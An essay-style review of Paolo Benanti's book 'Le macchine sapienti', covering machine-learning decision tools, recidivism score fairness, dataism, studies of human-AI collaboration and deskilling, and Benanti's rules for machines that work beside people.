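# Paolo Benanti's "Le macchine sapienti" on intelligent machines and human decision-making

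## The book and its account of machines that decide

*Le macchine sapienti. Intelligenze artificiali e decisioni umane* ("Sapient machines: artificial intelligences and human decisions") is a book for general readers by the Italian theologian Paolo Benanti. Marietti 1820 published the 157-page book in Bologna in 2018. Benanti asks what happens when machines that learn from data make decisions that people used to make, and answers that the person must keep priority over the algorithm.

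Benanti is a friar of the Franciscan Third Order Regular and teaches moral theology at the Gregorian University in Rome. He studied engineering before entering the order, and by 2018 technology was his main subject as a moralist. In September of that year, Italy's Ministry of Economic Development invited applications for a group of up to thirty experts to help draft a national strategy on AI. Pellicanò (2019), in *Ministry of Economic Development sets up two groups of experts*, reports that the ministry assigned ten seats each to companies, to research and public administration, and to labour, consumers and civil society. Benanti got one of the seats. The group first met on 21 January 2019, so the appointment marks the start of his public role and was hardly a credential behind the book.

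The reviewer Markus Krienke outlines the book as four chapters, two interludes and a conclusion. The first chapter collects cases in which machines already decide or help to decide. The third contains rules for machines that work beside people, and much of it matches Benanti's October 2017 article on work. In that article, he defines a sapient machine (*macchina sapiente*, or *machina sapiens*) as one that adapts its behaviour to its circumstances and so takes decisions of its own. He admits that he chose the word for its evocative power. *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019), by the Gruppo di Esperti MISE, whose thirty listed members include Benanti, describes even "artificial intelligence" as a probably misleading term, because current applications have nothing like human intelligence in either capacity or awareness.

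### How a program learns to decide

Most of the systems Benanti discusses depend on machine learning. The programmer supplies examples rather than writing the rules by hand, as older methods require, and the computer adjusts a set of numbers until the program's results fit the examples.

In an invented example, a court wants to know which defendants will commit another offence within two years. It has eight old cases, and for each it knows how many earlier convictions the person had and whether the person was under 25.

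| Past case | Earlier convictions | Under 25 | Reoffended | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | yes | no | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | yes | yes | 1 | 3 |
| E | 2 | no | no | 2 | 2 |
| F | 2 | yes | yes | 2 | 4 |
| G | 4 | no | yes | 4 | 4 |
| H | 4 | no | no | 4 | 4 |

The programmer decides that the score will add some number of points for each conviction and some number for youth, and that a total of 3 or more will mean a "high risk" flag. The computer has to find the two numbers. It starts with 1 point per conviction and none for youth, and gets three people wrong. D and F reoffended without being flagged, and H was flagged but did not reoffend. The computer then tries 2 points for youth. Now only H is wrong, so it keeps the change. The learning consists entirely of such adjustments. When a 22-year-old with two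 convictions comes before the court, the score is 2 + 2 = 4. Of the four people in the old cases who scored 3 or more, three reoffended, so the court takes the risk to be 75%.

Even this toy example has problems. G and H look identical in the data, so no choice of points can separate them, and H gets a worse score because of what G did. The 2 points for being young were kept because they removed two errors, which required no theory of why young people reoffend. The "reoffended" column records who came to the notice of the police, not who committed an offence.

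Real systems work the same way with far more numbers. The Gruppo di Esperti MISE give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that people labelled so that programs could learn to recognise what was in them.

In the 2017 article, Benanti begins his account with the claim that once researchers turn everything into numerical data, they rely on the correlation between two quantities and do without a coherent theory to explain it. His examples are the risk of asteroid impacts in different parts of the Earth, the public buildings that terrorists may attack, the votes of individual Americans in presidential elections and the short-term course of the stock market. In all of these, he holds, correlation predicts accurately enough without a scientific theory. Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, had already put the idea in its most provocative form in a 2008 essay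 called *The End of Theory*.

The examples are uneven. Astronomers use the law of gravitation to work out whether a known asteroid will hit the Earth, and use statistics only for asteroids they have not yet found. Short-term share prices remain hard to predict by any method. Predictions based on correlation without theory can also fail without warning. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from what people typed into the search engine, was often cited as a success until David Lazer and colleagues published *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). The paper showed that in early 2013 the service's estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official one. A narrower version of Benanti's claim is sound: a program can predict well even when neither its makers nor its users can explain why.

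He connects this with a definition of information that is common in computing and in the philosophy of information, under which information is data plus meaning. The number 39 is a datum. It becomes information when somebody takes it as a patient's temperature in degrees Celsius. Benanti is wary of the formula. He calls information a conceptual labyrinth and thinks the notion of data just as problematic, but he accepts that the definition has become a working standard, above all in fields that treat data and information as things in their own right. AI and robots, on his account, are what this picture of the world turns into when engineers build it. People first come to see the world as a series of data, then make machines that find patterns in the series, and then let the machines act on the patterns. (Dataism, the belief that whatever processes data best ought to decide, goes a step further,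 and Benanti opposes it.)

In a report that carries Benanti's name, the Gruppo di Esperti MISE points out that AI also includes older techniques, such as explicit knowledge representation, automated reasoning and planning. Engineers can use these to build systems that can be fully checked and that output their reasons in terms a human expert understands. Prediction without explanation is therefore a feature of machine learning, not of AI as such. This qualification matters less than it did when the report was written, because machine learning has produced nearly all the progress since then.

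### The decisions in the first chapter

Delegation here means letting a machine's output settle a choice that a person would otherwise make. The cases that reviewers report from the first chapter come from six fields, and how much people delegate varies greatly between them.

Work is the broadest area. In 2017 Benanti pointed to Uber's self-driving cars in Pittsburgh, the CyberKnife (a robot that aims radiation at tumours), factory robots that share a space with workers, and chatbots that take over tasks from lawyers, doctors and psychologists. Earlier machines replaced muscle but still needed a human mind to guide them. The new ones do part of the guiding themselves, judging the situation and adjusting to it. Benanti dislikes the habit of presenting this as a contest, which he blames on publicity like IBM's for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, and for Watson, which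 won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. (He dates the chess victory to 1996, when Deep Blue took a game but lost the match; it won the rematch in 1997.) He insists that such machines were never meant to compete with people, and he proposes a partnership that he writes as "(homo+machina) sapiens". The partnership is a reasonable hope, but his claim about what the machines were meant for is hard to reconcile with Deep Blue, which IBM built to beat a world champion.

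The example from health monitoring is Ginger.io, an American company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its phone app recorded how much patients moved, called and sent messages. It alerted a carer when the pattern changed in a way that might mean depression, but a person still decided what to do.

The chapter cites success rates of 20 to 35% for in vitro fertilisation. With odds like these, a clinic has little evidence for choosing among embryos, and a couple has little for deciding whether to try again. A program trained on the outcomes of earlier treatments can rank the embryos or estimate the couple's chances. The clinic may still make the final decision, but a ranking can strongly influence staff who have no better guidance.

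Judges in many American states also see a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending when they decide on bail, sentence or parole. The score is formally advisory. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult such a score at sentencing, provided it did not determine the sentence. It is less clear how far a judge can set aside a score marked "high risk" in practice.

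The last two examples are Chinese social credit and autonomous weapons. According to the book, social credit hands over to machines the judgment of a citizen's whole conduct. An autonomous weapon takes over the choice of whom to attack, because once someone has switched it on, it selects and strikes targets without a further human order.

In 2017, Benanti wrote that such machines appeal to people because, in some of the most delicate situations, time to decide is scarcer than intelligence. This explanation fits weapons well, but not parole hearings or fertility clinics, where nobody has to decide in a fraction of a second. There, people hope for more accurate or more consistent judgments, and researchers can test whether the machines provide them.

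Researchers have thoroughly tested the risk scores used in courts, above all COMPAS, a commercial product that draws on a 137-item questionnaire. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to people recruited online who had no legal training. Their pooled guesses were right in 67% of cases, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and number of earlier convictions did as well as COMPAS. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues partly defended the algorithms in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). Dressel and Farid had told participants after every guess whether it was right, which is feedback judges don't get. When Lin and colleagues withheld that information, people did worse than the algorithms.

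If two facts predict as well as 137 questions, the court could use a simple written rule and would not need an inscrutable program to make the prediction. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps the formula a trade secret. Publishing the formula would solve that problem, but publication would not make a large neural network understandable.

The fairness of the scores is a harder problem. In *Machine Bias* (2016) Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants as higher risk and 23% of the white ones. The company replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups: around six in ten of those who received one did reoffend. Both statements are true. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why they can hardly avoid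 being true together. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, then

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate,

where precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the detection rate is the share of reoffenders who get a flag. Suppose both rates are 60% in two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 reoffend: the score flags 30 of them and also 20 of the 50 harmless people, a false alarm rate of 40%. In the second group 20 reoffend: the score flags 12 of them and 8 of the 80 harmless people, which is 10%. No better program removes the gap while the groups differ in *p* and the predictions are imperfect. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and that is a moral choice that the data cannot make. It is better support for Benanti's general position than anything in the accuracy figures.

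The Chinese case is now weak evidence about decisions handed to machines. The state never gave every person a single "citizen score", as the Western press reported. Rogier Creemers, in *China's Social Credit System* (2018), and Vincent Brussee, in *China's social credit score – untangling myth from reality* (2022), describe separate schemes under a 2014 government plan. Courts keep a blacklist of people who disobey judgments, often over debts, and bar them from flights and high-speed trains. The blacklist is harsh, but a court puts the names on it. Some towns tried giving residents points; Rongcheng, on the east coast, started everyone at 1,000. Sesame Credit, the source of many of the stories, was an optional commercial score from the payments company Ant Financial. Much of the system deals with businesses, and little of it uses machine learning.

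### The Blippar post and two of its forecasts

Benanti opens the book with a light 2017 blog post for Blippar, a British company that makes augmented-reality software. The writer of the post, *10 fascinating facts about AI for digital natives*, has just turned sixteen and takes Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, for granted, while the parents marvel at computers that drive cars and win at chess. The post then lists ten items, including robot pets, a six-legged robot that learned to walk again after losing two legs, and a forecast of marriage between humans and robots by 2050. It was only lightly checked and describes David Levy, who made the marriage forecast, as a university student. Levy was a chess master and author who had taken a doctorate on the subject in 2007, in his sixties.

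The post works as an introduction to the book because of its tone. A generation that finds nothing strange in a talking telephone is also unlikely to ask what the telephone should decide. Benanti says, figuratively, that after decades of people questioning machines, the machine now questions us. He had explained the idea in 2017, when he argued that each wave of machines forces people to ask again what is distinctively human about their work. The industrial revolutions showed that it is neither energy nor speed. He thinks sapient machines show that thinking and adapting to a situation are not exclusively human either.

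Two of the ten facts are forecasts with dates, so they can be checked. One is that AI will reach the intelligence of an adult by 2029, up from that of a four-year-old in 2013. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had been giving the 2029 date for years. The comparison with a four-year-old comes from an experiment at the University of Illinois at Chicago, where researchers gave a program called ConceptNet the verbal part of a children's intelligence test. Its total score was about average for that age, but it did very badly on "why" questions.

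In 2017 most readers could take the 2029 forecast as entertainment, but for intellectual tasks it now looks cautious. By December 2026, with three years still to run, the best systems outdo most adults in mathematics, programming and much ordinary desk work. Their abilities remain uneven, as ConceptNet's were, and "the intelligence of an adult" is not a single thing that a test could measure.

The other forecast was distorted in retelling. According to Blippar, 85% of customer interactions would need no human staff by the end of the decade, and human customer service was probably finished. The figure came from a brochure for a 2011 event by Gartner, an American research and advisory company. In the wording that Digital Leadership Associates repeat, Gartner expected customers to manage 85% of their relationships with a company without dealing with a human by 2020. The retelling changed "relationships"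 to "interactions" and added the claim about the end of human customer service.

Gartner's later figures never came near the forecast of 85%. Gartner (2015) estimated that nearly 60% of customer service contacts had needed a human agent in 2014, and expected the share to fall to a third by 2017. Just before the deadline, Gartner (2019) found that only 9% of customers solved their problems entirely by self-service. Companies had a financial reason to want more self-service, since a live contact cost them about $8 and an automated one about 10 cents, yet the volume of live calls was not falling. In a December 2023 survey, Gartner (2024) found that self-service fully resolved 14% of problems, and only 36% of those that customers called very simple. These surveys do not measure exactly what the forecast predicted, since someone who checks a bank balance online twenty times and telephones once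 has managed most of the relationship alone. But the gap is too large for this difference to explain.

Customer service in 2026 is changing quickly, in a way that neither the brochure nor the post predicted. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, found in a survey of March and April that 66% of customer service organisations use these programs, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, up from 39% a year earlier. Customers are less keen on companies' own AI. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, use of company chatbots had not changed since 2022, while use of outside AI tools for customer service had nearly doubled in a year. Of the customers who use generative AI, 58% had let it complete a task for them, so some customers now also delegate their dealings with companies to AI.

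Companies still employ people in customer service. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported in May that overseas call centres were still adding jobs. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 heads of customer service in autumn 2025 and found that 63% were gradually shrinking their frontline staff by not replacing people who left, 31% had made or planned layoffs because of AI, and 85% were giving their human agents additional duties. Even Salesforce, which sells AI for customer service, forecast in *AI Expected to Resolve Half of Service Cases by 2027, Data Shows* (2025) a smaller share than the 85% Gartner had expected by 2020.

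## Why the book keeps judgment with human beings

Nobody gives up much by letting a program argue with a phone company. Benanti objects to delegating heavier decisions, and he gives his reasons in the book's second chapter and its two interludes. Pieced together from the reviews, the argument runs as follows:

1. Only human beings determine their actions by reason, and only they answer for what they do.
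2. They do this through technology, and always have.
3. A map made of data never equals the reality it represents.
4. Human choices draw on emotion as well as calculation.
5. Machines may therefore assist people's decisions, but should not replace the person who decides.

The argument has a gap, because its premises describe what people and data are like, while its conclusion is about what ought to happen. To reach that conclusion, Benanti needs the unstated premise that whoever decides an important matter in another person's life must be able to answer for it. Most readers would probably accept this premise, and it supports the conclusion more than the remarks about maps and emotions do.

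### Reason, tools and the techno-human condition

Benanti cites the German philosopher Max Scheler for the claim about reason. In *The Human Place in the Cosmos* (1928), Scheler took seriously the new experiments in which chimpanzees used sticks and stacked boxes to reach fruit. He concluded that practical intelligence is not exclusively human, and that a clever chimpanzee and the inventor Edison differ only in degree, though the difference is very large. According to Scheler, only people can step back from their drives, see things apart from their own needs, and refuse an impulse.

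This makes Scheler useful, because a defence of human judgment based on cleverness would now be in trouble. In *Moral Action in the New Digital Reality*, Giacobello and Giunta (2026) make the riskier argument that machines only recognise patterns in symbols, and that no improvement will ever turn this into understanding. Philosophers have disputed that claim for decades, and Benanti's conclusion doesn't depend on it. Giacobello and Giunta argue more convincingly that people are responsible for the results because they design these systems and decide to use them.

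The second premise is Benanti's idea of the techno-human condition, a phrase that Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz had already used as the title of a 2011 book. In *The urgency of an algorethics*, Benanti (2023) defines it as the way humans have always lived, using tools to deal with their environment. The anthropologist Arnold Gehlen had described humans as deficient animals who use tools to compensate for their lack of fur, claws and reliable instincts. Benanti reverses this and attributes tools to a surplus. For example, a student takes notes at a lecture because she wants to keep more than her memory can hold, a desire that a dog does not have.

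Benanti counts language as a technology, and follows the historian Alfred Crosby in arguing that printing, maps and clocks led Europeans to see the world as quantities. Before the mechanical clock, for example, an hour lasted longer in summer than in winter. Computers have extended this habit and encouraged what Benanti considers an illusion, that calculation alone can solve human problems once somebody has turned them into statistics and equations.

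Benanti's idea of the techno-human condition means he cannot ask people to decide as they did before technology, because there was no such time. But his opponents could use the same idea to argue that people who handed part of their memory to notebooks can also hand part of their judgment to programs. One answer is that a notebook gives back what its owner wrote in it, while a program gives a verdict on grounds that its user did not supply and may not know. Benanti's own answer, in the 2023 article, is that knowing how a car's brakes work does not tell the driver where to go, and the destination is for people to choose.

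This separation of ends from means is attractive but hard to maintain in practice. Even a program that only ranks embryos by their chance of a live birth reflects its builder's decision that the clinic should maximise that chance, rather than, say, protect the mother's safety or reduce the number of treatments a couple has to go through.

### Dataism and the authority of feelings

Dataism sees the universe as a flow of data and living things as systems for processing it, and it would let the best data processor decide. Krienke credits Benanti with coining the word. Another reviewer, Leonardo De Chirico, traces it to *Homo Deus* by the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2015 in Hebrew, 2016 in English). De Chirico is right that Benanti's version comes from Harari, but the word is older than either book.

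In *The New York Times* on 4 February 2013, the columnist David Brooks called "data-ism" the rising philosophy of the day. By this he meant the assumptions that people should measure everything they can, that data filters out emotion and ideology, and that it will help to foretell the future. *Data-ism and Data Mania, 2013 and 1971* (2013) sets his column beside an earlier complaint, from 1971, about "data mania" among record-keepers who seemed to measure a man by the size of his file. The media scholar José van Dijck gave dataism a more political sense in *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance* (2014), describing it as a widespread secular belief that leads masses of people to trust companies with their personal information.

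The passage that reviewers cite from page 98 of Benanti's book closely resembles the abstract of *The Rise of Data Religion*, a lecture Harari gave at Cambridge (Harari, 2016). In this argument, modern societies give the highest authority to feelings: voters choose governments, customers choose products, and people marry whom they love. But feelings, on this view, are calculations that evolution built into the body, so that fear of a snake is a quick estimate of danger. A machine with enough biometric data and computing power could do the same calculations better, and authority would pass to it. Elections and free markets would become as obsolete as "rain dances and flint knives".

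Harari does not recommend this. In *Big data, Google and the end of free will* (2016), he warns that dataism may conquer the world even if it is wrong about life, as other mistaken creeds have done. In *Il Dataismo*, Morabito (2026) treats Harari's thesis as an interpretive hypothesis, not an established finding. He adds that Harari admits the thesis does not explain how subjective experience arises.

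Harari's main example is the actress Angelina Jolie. In 2013 Jolie learned that she carried a mutation of the BRCA1 gene, which according to the databases gave her an 87% probability of breast cancer, and she had both breasts removed although she felt well. The probability alone could not settle what she should do, though Harari has the algorithms telling her to act at once. Other women with the mutation choose frequent scans instead because they weigh the operation, the fear and the risk differently, and nobody can show from a database that they are mistaken.

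The 87% estimate has not held up well either. It came from families that researchers had selected because many members had cancer. When Karoline Kuchenbaecker and colleagues followed nearly 10,000 women with BRCA mutations in *Risks of Breast, Ovarian, and Contralateral Breast Cancer* (2017), they put the risk for BRCA1 at 72% by the age of 80. That risk is still alarming and might well have led Jolie to the same choice, but the estimate she relied on was 15 percentage points too high.

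### Partial maps, misleading feelings and better predictions

Benanti is right that data is not reality, but people also work from an incomplete picture of it. A doctor who sees a patient for fifteen minutes knows only a few symptoms, a few test results and whatever the patient remembers to mention. Sometimes data gives a better picture than the doctor has.

Statistical analysis is sometimes worse than human intuition in ways that are hard to see. Brooks's favourite example of data correcting intuition was basketball. Players and fans believe in the "hot hand", a spell in which a player who has just scored is likelier to score again, but a 1985 study by Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky found no such effect. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a mistake in the study's statistics. When a fair coin is tossed three times, six of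 the eight possible sequences contain a toss that follows a head. The shares of those tosses that are heads are 1, ½, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which average 5/12, or about 42%, not 50%. A player who scores equally often after a hit and after a miss in a short series is therefore doing better after hits than chance would predict. After correcting for this, Miller and Sanjurjo found the hot hand in the data of the original shooting experiment, as players and fans had believed.

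A medical case shows the harm such mistakes can do. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It estimated need by predicting each patient's future medical costs. Because the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program ranked black patients too low. Correcting this would have raised the black share of those selected from 18% to 47%. The example supports Benanti's premise, but the researchers found the error through further data analysis.

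Benanti's premise about emotion is true as a description. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who could still reason well despite damage to a part of the brain that links feeling to choice. One spent nearly half an hour weighing two possible dates for an appointment and could not settle on either, because without feeling nothing matters enough to end the deliberation.

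But feelings also influence decisions when they shouldn't. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (2018), Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. Benanti needs a narrower claim, that feelings help people to recognise what is worth caring about. Scheler supports this claim better than he supports the premise about reason, since his ethics rests on the idea that people grasp values through feeling. The narrower claim is also the right point on which to challenge Harari, because if feelings were only estimates of odds, a better estimator ought to replace them.

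*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, examined 136 studies that compared expert judgment, mostly in medicine and psychology, with simple formulas or fixed rules. These rules long predate current AI, but on average they predicted about 10% more accurately than the experts. They were clearly better in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly better in at most 16%.

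The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, also gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a highly accurate formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Tuesday. Anyone who learns that the professor broke a leg that morning should ignore the prediction. People can notice facts that nobody thought to put in the data. Meehl added that experts think they have found such facts far too often, and that most of the exceptions they make worsen the predictions.

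Benanti's defenders can reply that accuracy does not settle who is entitled to decide. If a program could predict every citizen's vote perfectly, the government could save money by cancelling the election and installing the same winner. People would rightly be furious, because an election gives a government its authority as well as recording what voters want. Similarly, a competent patient may refuse chemotherapy even if a program correctly predicts that she will regret it. I can think of no level of accuracy that would change this.

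The reply works for decisions that belong to somebody, such as a patient's treatment or a people's choice of government, but less well for questions of fact. A shadow on a scan either is a tumour or isn't, and most patients want whoever or whatever is most likely to get it right. Benanti blurs this difference in FBK Magazine's *L'intelligenza artificiale cambia il modo con cui facciamo tutte le cose* (2020), where he observes that two doctors may give different diagnoses or propose different treatments without one being guilty and the other innocent. Both may be right about treatment, but a doctor may be blameless and still give a wrong diagnosis.

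Responsibility also does not require a person to make every decision. Hospitals are already responsible for blood cell counts that laboratory machines make and no one repeats. A person whose only job is to approve a machine's output may take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

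### The doctor and the budget

In a December 2019 interview, Benanti contrasted AI that helps a doctor choose with AI that replaces the doctor to save money. The program may be the same in both cases. Suppose it reads scans and recommends treatments. In one hospital, a doctor considers the recommendation, looks at the scan and talks to the patient, who prefers a shorter life at home to a longer one on a ward. Another hospital has dismissed the doctor and emails the recommendation to the patient. Even if the program is excellent, the second patient has no doctor to talk to about wanting to be at home, or to notice if the scan belongs to someone else.

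Saving money can be a good motive, because a hospital can spend what it saves on one patient on another. In places without doctors, the alternative to a program is a long wait or no care at all. A program can also take over some of the doctors' work while helping them with the rest. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group, as is normal. In the AI group, a program rated each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read only those with the highest rating, while one read the others. The program also marked images to help the radiologists. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this cut the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers. Jessie Gommers and colleagues followed the women for two years and reported in 2026 that cancers which surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000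 women) than with the usual method (1.76).

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues tested how well people do with a chatbot and no doctor. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full descriptions, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever they normally would. Chatbot users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones ask better questions, but part of a doctor's work is finding out which details matter.

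### What happens when people decide with AI

Benanti has kept returning to this problem, including in *Algorethics*, a 2022 Oxford talk for the Institute for Ethics in AI. The question in its abstract is how to avoid removing humans from decisions when machines can take their place. Keeping a person involved seems the obvious answer, and experimenters have tested how well it works.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI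 73% and the pair 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

Whether human review helps depends on knowing when to overrule the program. Suppose the program is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor changes its answer in 15. If the doctor corrects 5 of its 10 errors but also spoils 10 right answers, the total falls to 85, which is worse than the program alone. In the meta-analysis, pairs tended to gain when the people were initially better than the program and to lose when the program was better. Programs have improved a great deal since 2023, so the second case is now more common.

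Doctors can go wrong by ignoring good advice. When Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Doctors can also follow bad advice from AI. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025). All 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output, and all were free to disregard it. Half of them got sound recommendations from a chatbot on six cases. The other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. The experiment was small and used written cases, but it suggests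 that even doctors trained to check AI output can be misled by its errors.

Loss of skill is a slower danger. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that had introduced a program for spotting polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When experienced doctors worked without the program, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before it arrived, but in only 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the program and searched less carefully without it. But patients were not assigned at random, and the centres did far more examinations in the second period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may account for some of the fall. Three months is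 also a short time for experts to forget a skill, so they may only have lost the habit of looking hard.

Beginners may never acquire the skill. The best evidence comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who let it write the code.

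Keeping a person in the decision protects their right to decide, but it protects judgment only if they can still judge. Hospitals could ask doctors to record their own opinion before they see the program's, schedule regular sessions without it, and plant known errors to see who catches them. All of this takes time, and a hospital that bought the program to save money has little reason to pay for that time. Without these measures, its doctors would keep their titles and go on signing the reports, but the program would gradually shift from Benanti's helpful kind of AI to the kind that replaces them.

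## The rules the book sets for machines and institutions

Doctors can keep using their own judgment only if the machines they work with allow it. In the third chapter, Benanti sets out how machines should behave in what he calls a mixed environment, where people and autonomous machines act side by side. Much of the chapter matches a 2017 article that contains one general rule and four requirements. Benanti had listed them three months earlier in an interview with Bernardoni (2017) for the Italian site Settimana News.

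### Do no harm

The book applies the medical maxim *primum non nocere*, "first, do no harm", to machines. A machine must never injure people if it can avoid it, and if every option injures somebody, it must choose the lesser evil. Benanti supports this rule with a case he attributes to the philosopher Philippa Foot. He says she devised it in 1967, when engineers were trying out driverless vehicles for airport passengers. One vehicle is about to hit another carrying five people, and can spare them only by swerving into a pedestrian. In his account, Foot concludes that programmers must build the rule into autonomous machines.

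In the original case, from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men at work on one and one man on the other. The case has no second vehicle, pedestrian or machine that decides. The doctrine in the title is Catholic and holds that people may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that they may not aim at, so Benanti's slip is odd for a Catholic moral theologian. His footnote cites two books about robots instead of Foot's paper, so he may have learned of the case second-hand.

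The mistake matters because Foot's answer contains more than "choose the lesser evil". She asks why the driver should steer towards the one man when a judge may not have an innocent man executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. She separates the duty not to injure from the weaker duty to help. The driver will injure somebody on either track, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would injure one person to help others, which the duty to help does not generally justify. A machine that simply minimised deaths would treat the two cases alike. It could also recommend killing a patient to make a serum for several others, as in another of Foot's examples. Benanti would certainly reject such a killing, but his wording of the rule does not exclude it.

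The rule is also hard to apply to ordinary machines. The CyberKnife, one of Benanti's examples, sends radiation through healthy tissue to reach a tumour, and every car journey puts people at risk. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and for whose benefit.

### Four things a machine must learn

Benanti argues that a machine that works with people must be harmless and must also learn four things, which he sees as a way of putting the worker's dignity into practice.

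Benanti calls the first rule intuition. Someone who sees a colleague struggling with an armful of parcels understands at once and takes a few. A machine should likewise work out what people are trying to do and adapt to it.

Intelligibility means that people can understand the machine's own actions. A robot arm reaching for one jar in a row takes the path that uses the least time and energy, whereas a person reaches in a way that lets others see which jar they are reaching for. Benanti wants robots to do the same, partly for safety, since workers who cannot tell where the arm is going may get in its way.

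To explain adaptability, Benanti describes a self-driving car that has to adapt to its passenger as well as to heavy traffic. Its slow lane changes exasperate one passenger, while another finds its driving aggressive and spends the whole journey expecting a crash.

Adequacy of goals concerns when a machine should stop. A robot vacuum cleaner's goal can be to collect dust or to collect as much dust as possible. The second goal is fine in a building full of machines, but if people in the room have other priorities, the robot should clean a little and come back later. Benanti apologetically calls this "artificial humility", and draws from it the rule that the person has priority over the algorithm.

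Fossa (2020), in *Robot morali?*, explains why such vocabulary can mislead. Engineers describe machines in words for human abilities because they have no others, and readers then forget that a machine that "decides" is running a program. For Fossa, moral robots only reflect the convictions of the people who program them. On this view, the vacuum cleaner has no humility, and its maker has decided in advance whose wishes count and how long cleaning can be delayed.

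### Measuring whether people can read a robot

Engineers had found a way to measure something close to intelligibility before Benanti wrote about it. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties. A movement is predictable if it is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out quickly. Their measure is

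legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where G* is the robot's real goal and P is the probability that the observer gives it after watching the path so far. The weight *f*(*t*) is the time remaining, so a correct guess counts for more if it comes early.

The model estimates P by assuming that people expect efficient movement. Suppose there are two jars, equally likely to be the goal, and a direct reach to either takes 10 units of effort. The hand has used 5 units and needs at least 5.5 more to reach the right-hand jar, or 7.5 to reach the left-hand one. The movement wastes 0.5 units if the goal is on the right and 2.5 if it is on the left. The model gives these detours weights of e^−0.5 and e^−2.5, which makes the right-hand jar 88% likely to be the goal.

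Suppose the observer guesses at four moments, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. During a direct reach, the observer might give the correct jar probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, for a score of 0.56. If the arm swings out to the right early on, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, for a score of 0.72, though the swing takes more energy.

Benanti contrasts optimisation and intelligibility too sharply, since a legible robot also optimises something, namely how soon people understand it. He is right that legibility can conflict with efficiency, and experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that legible and predictable movements can differ. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), legibility improved as the robot exaggerated its departure from the expected path, but beyond a certain point observers became confused and less confident about its intent.

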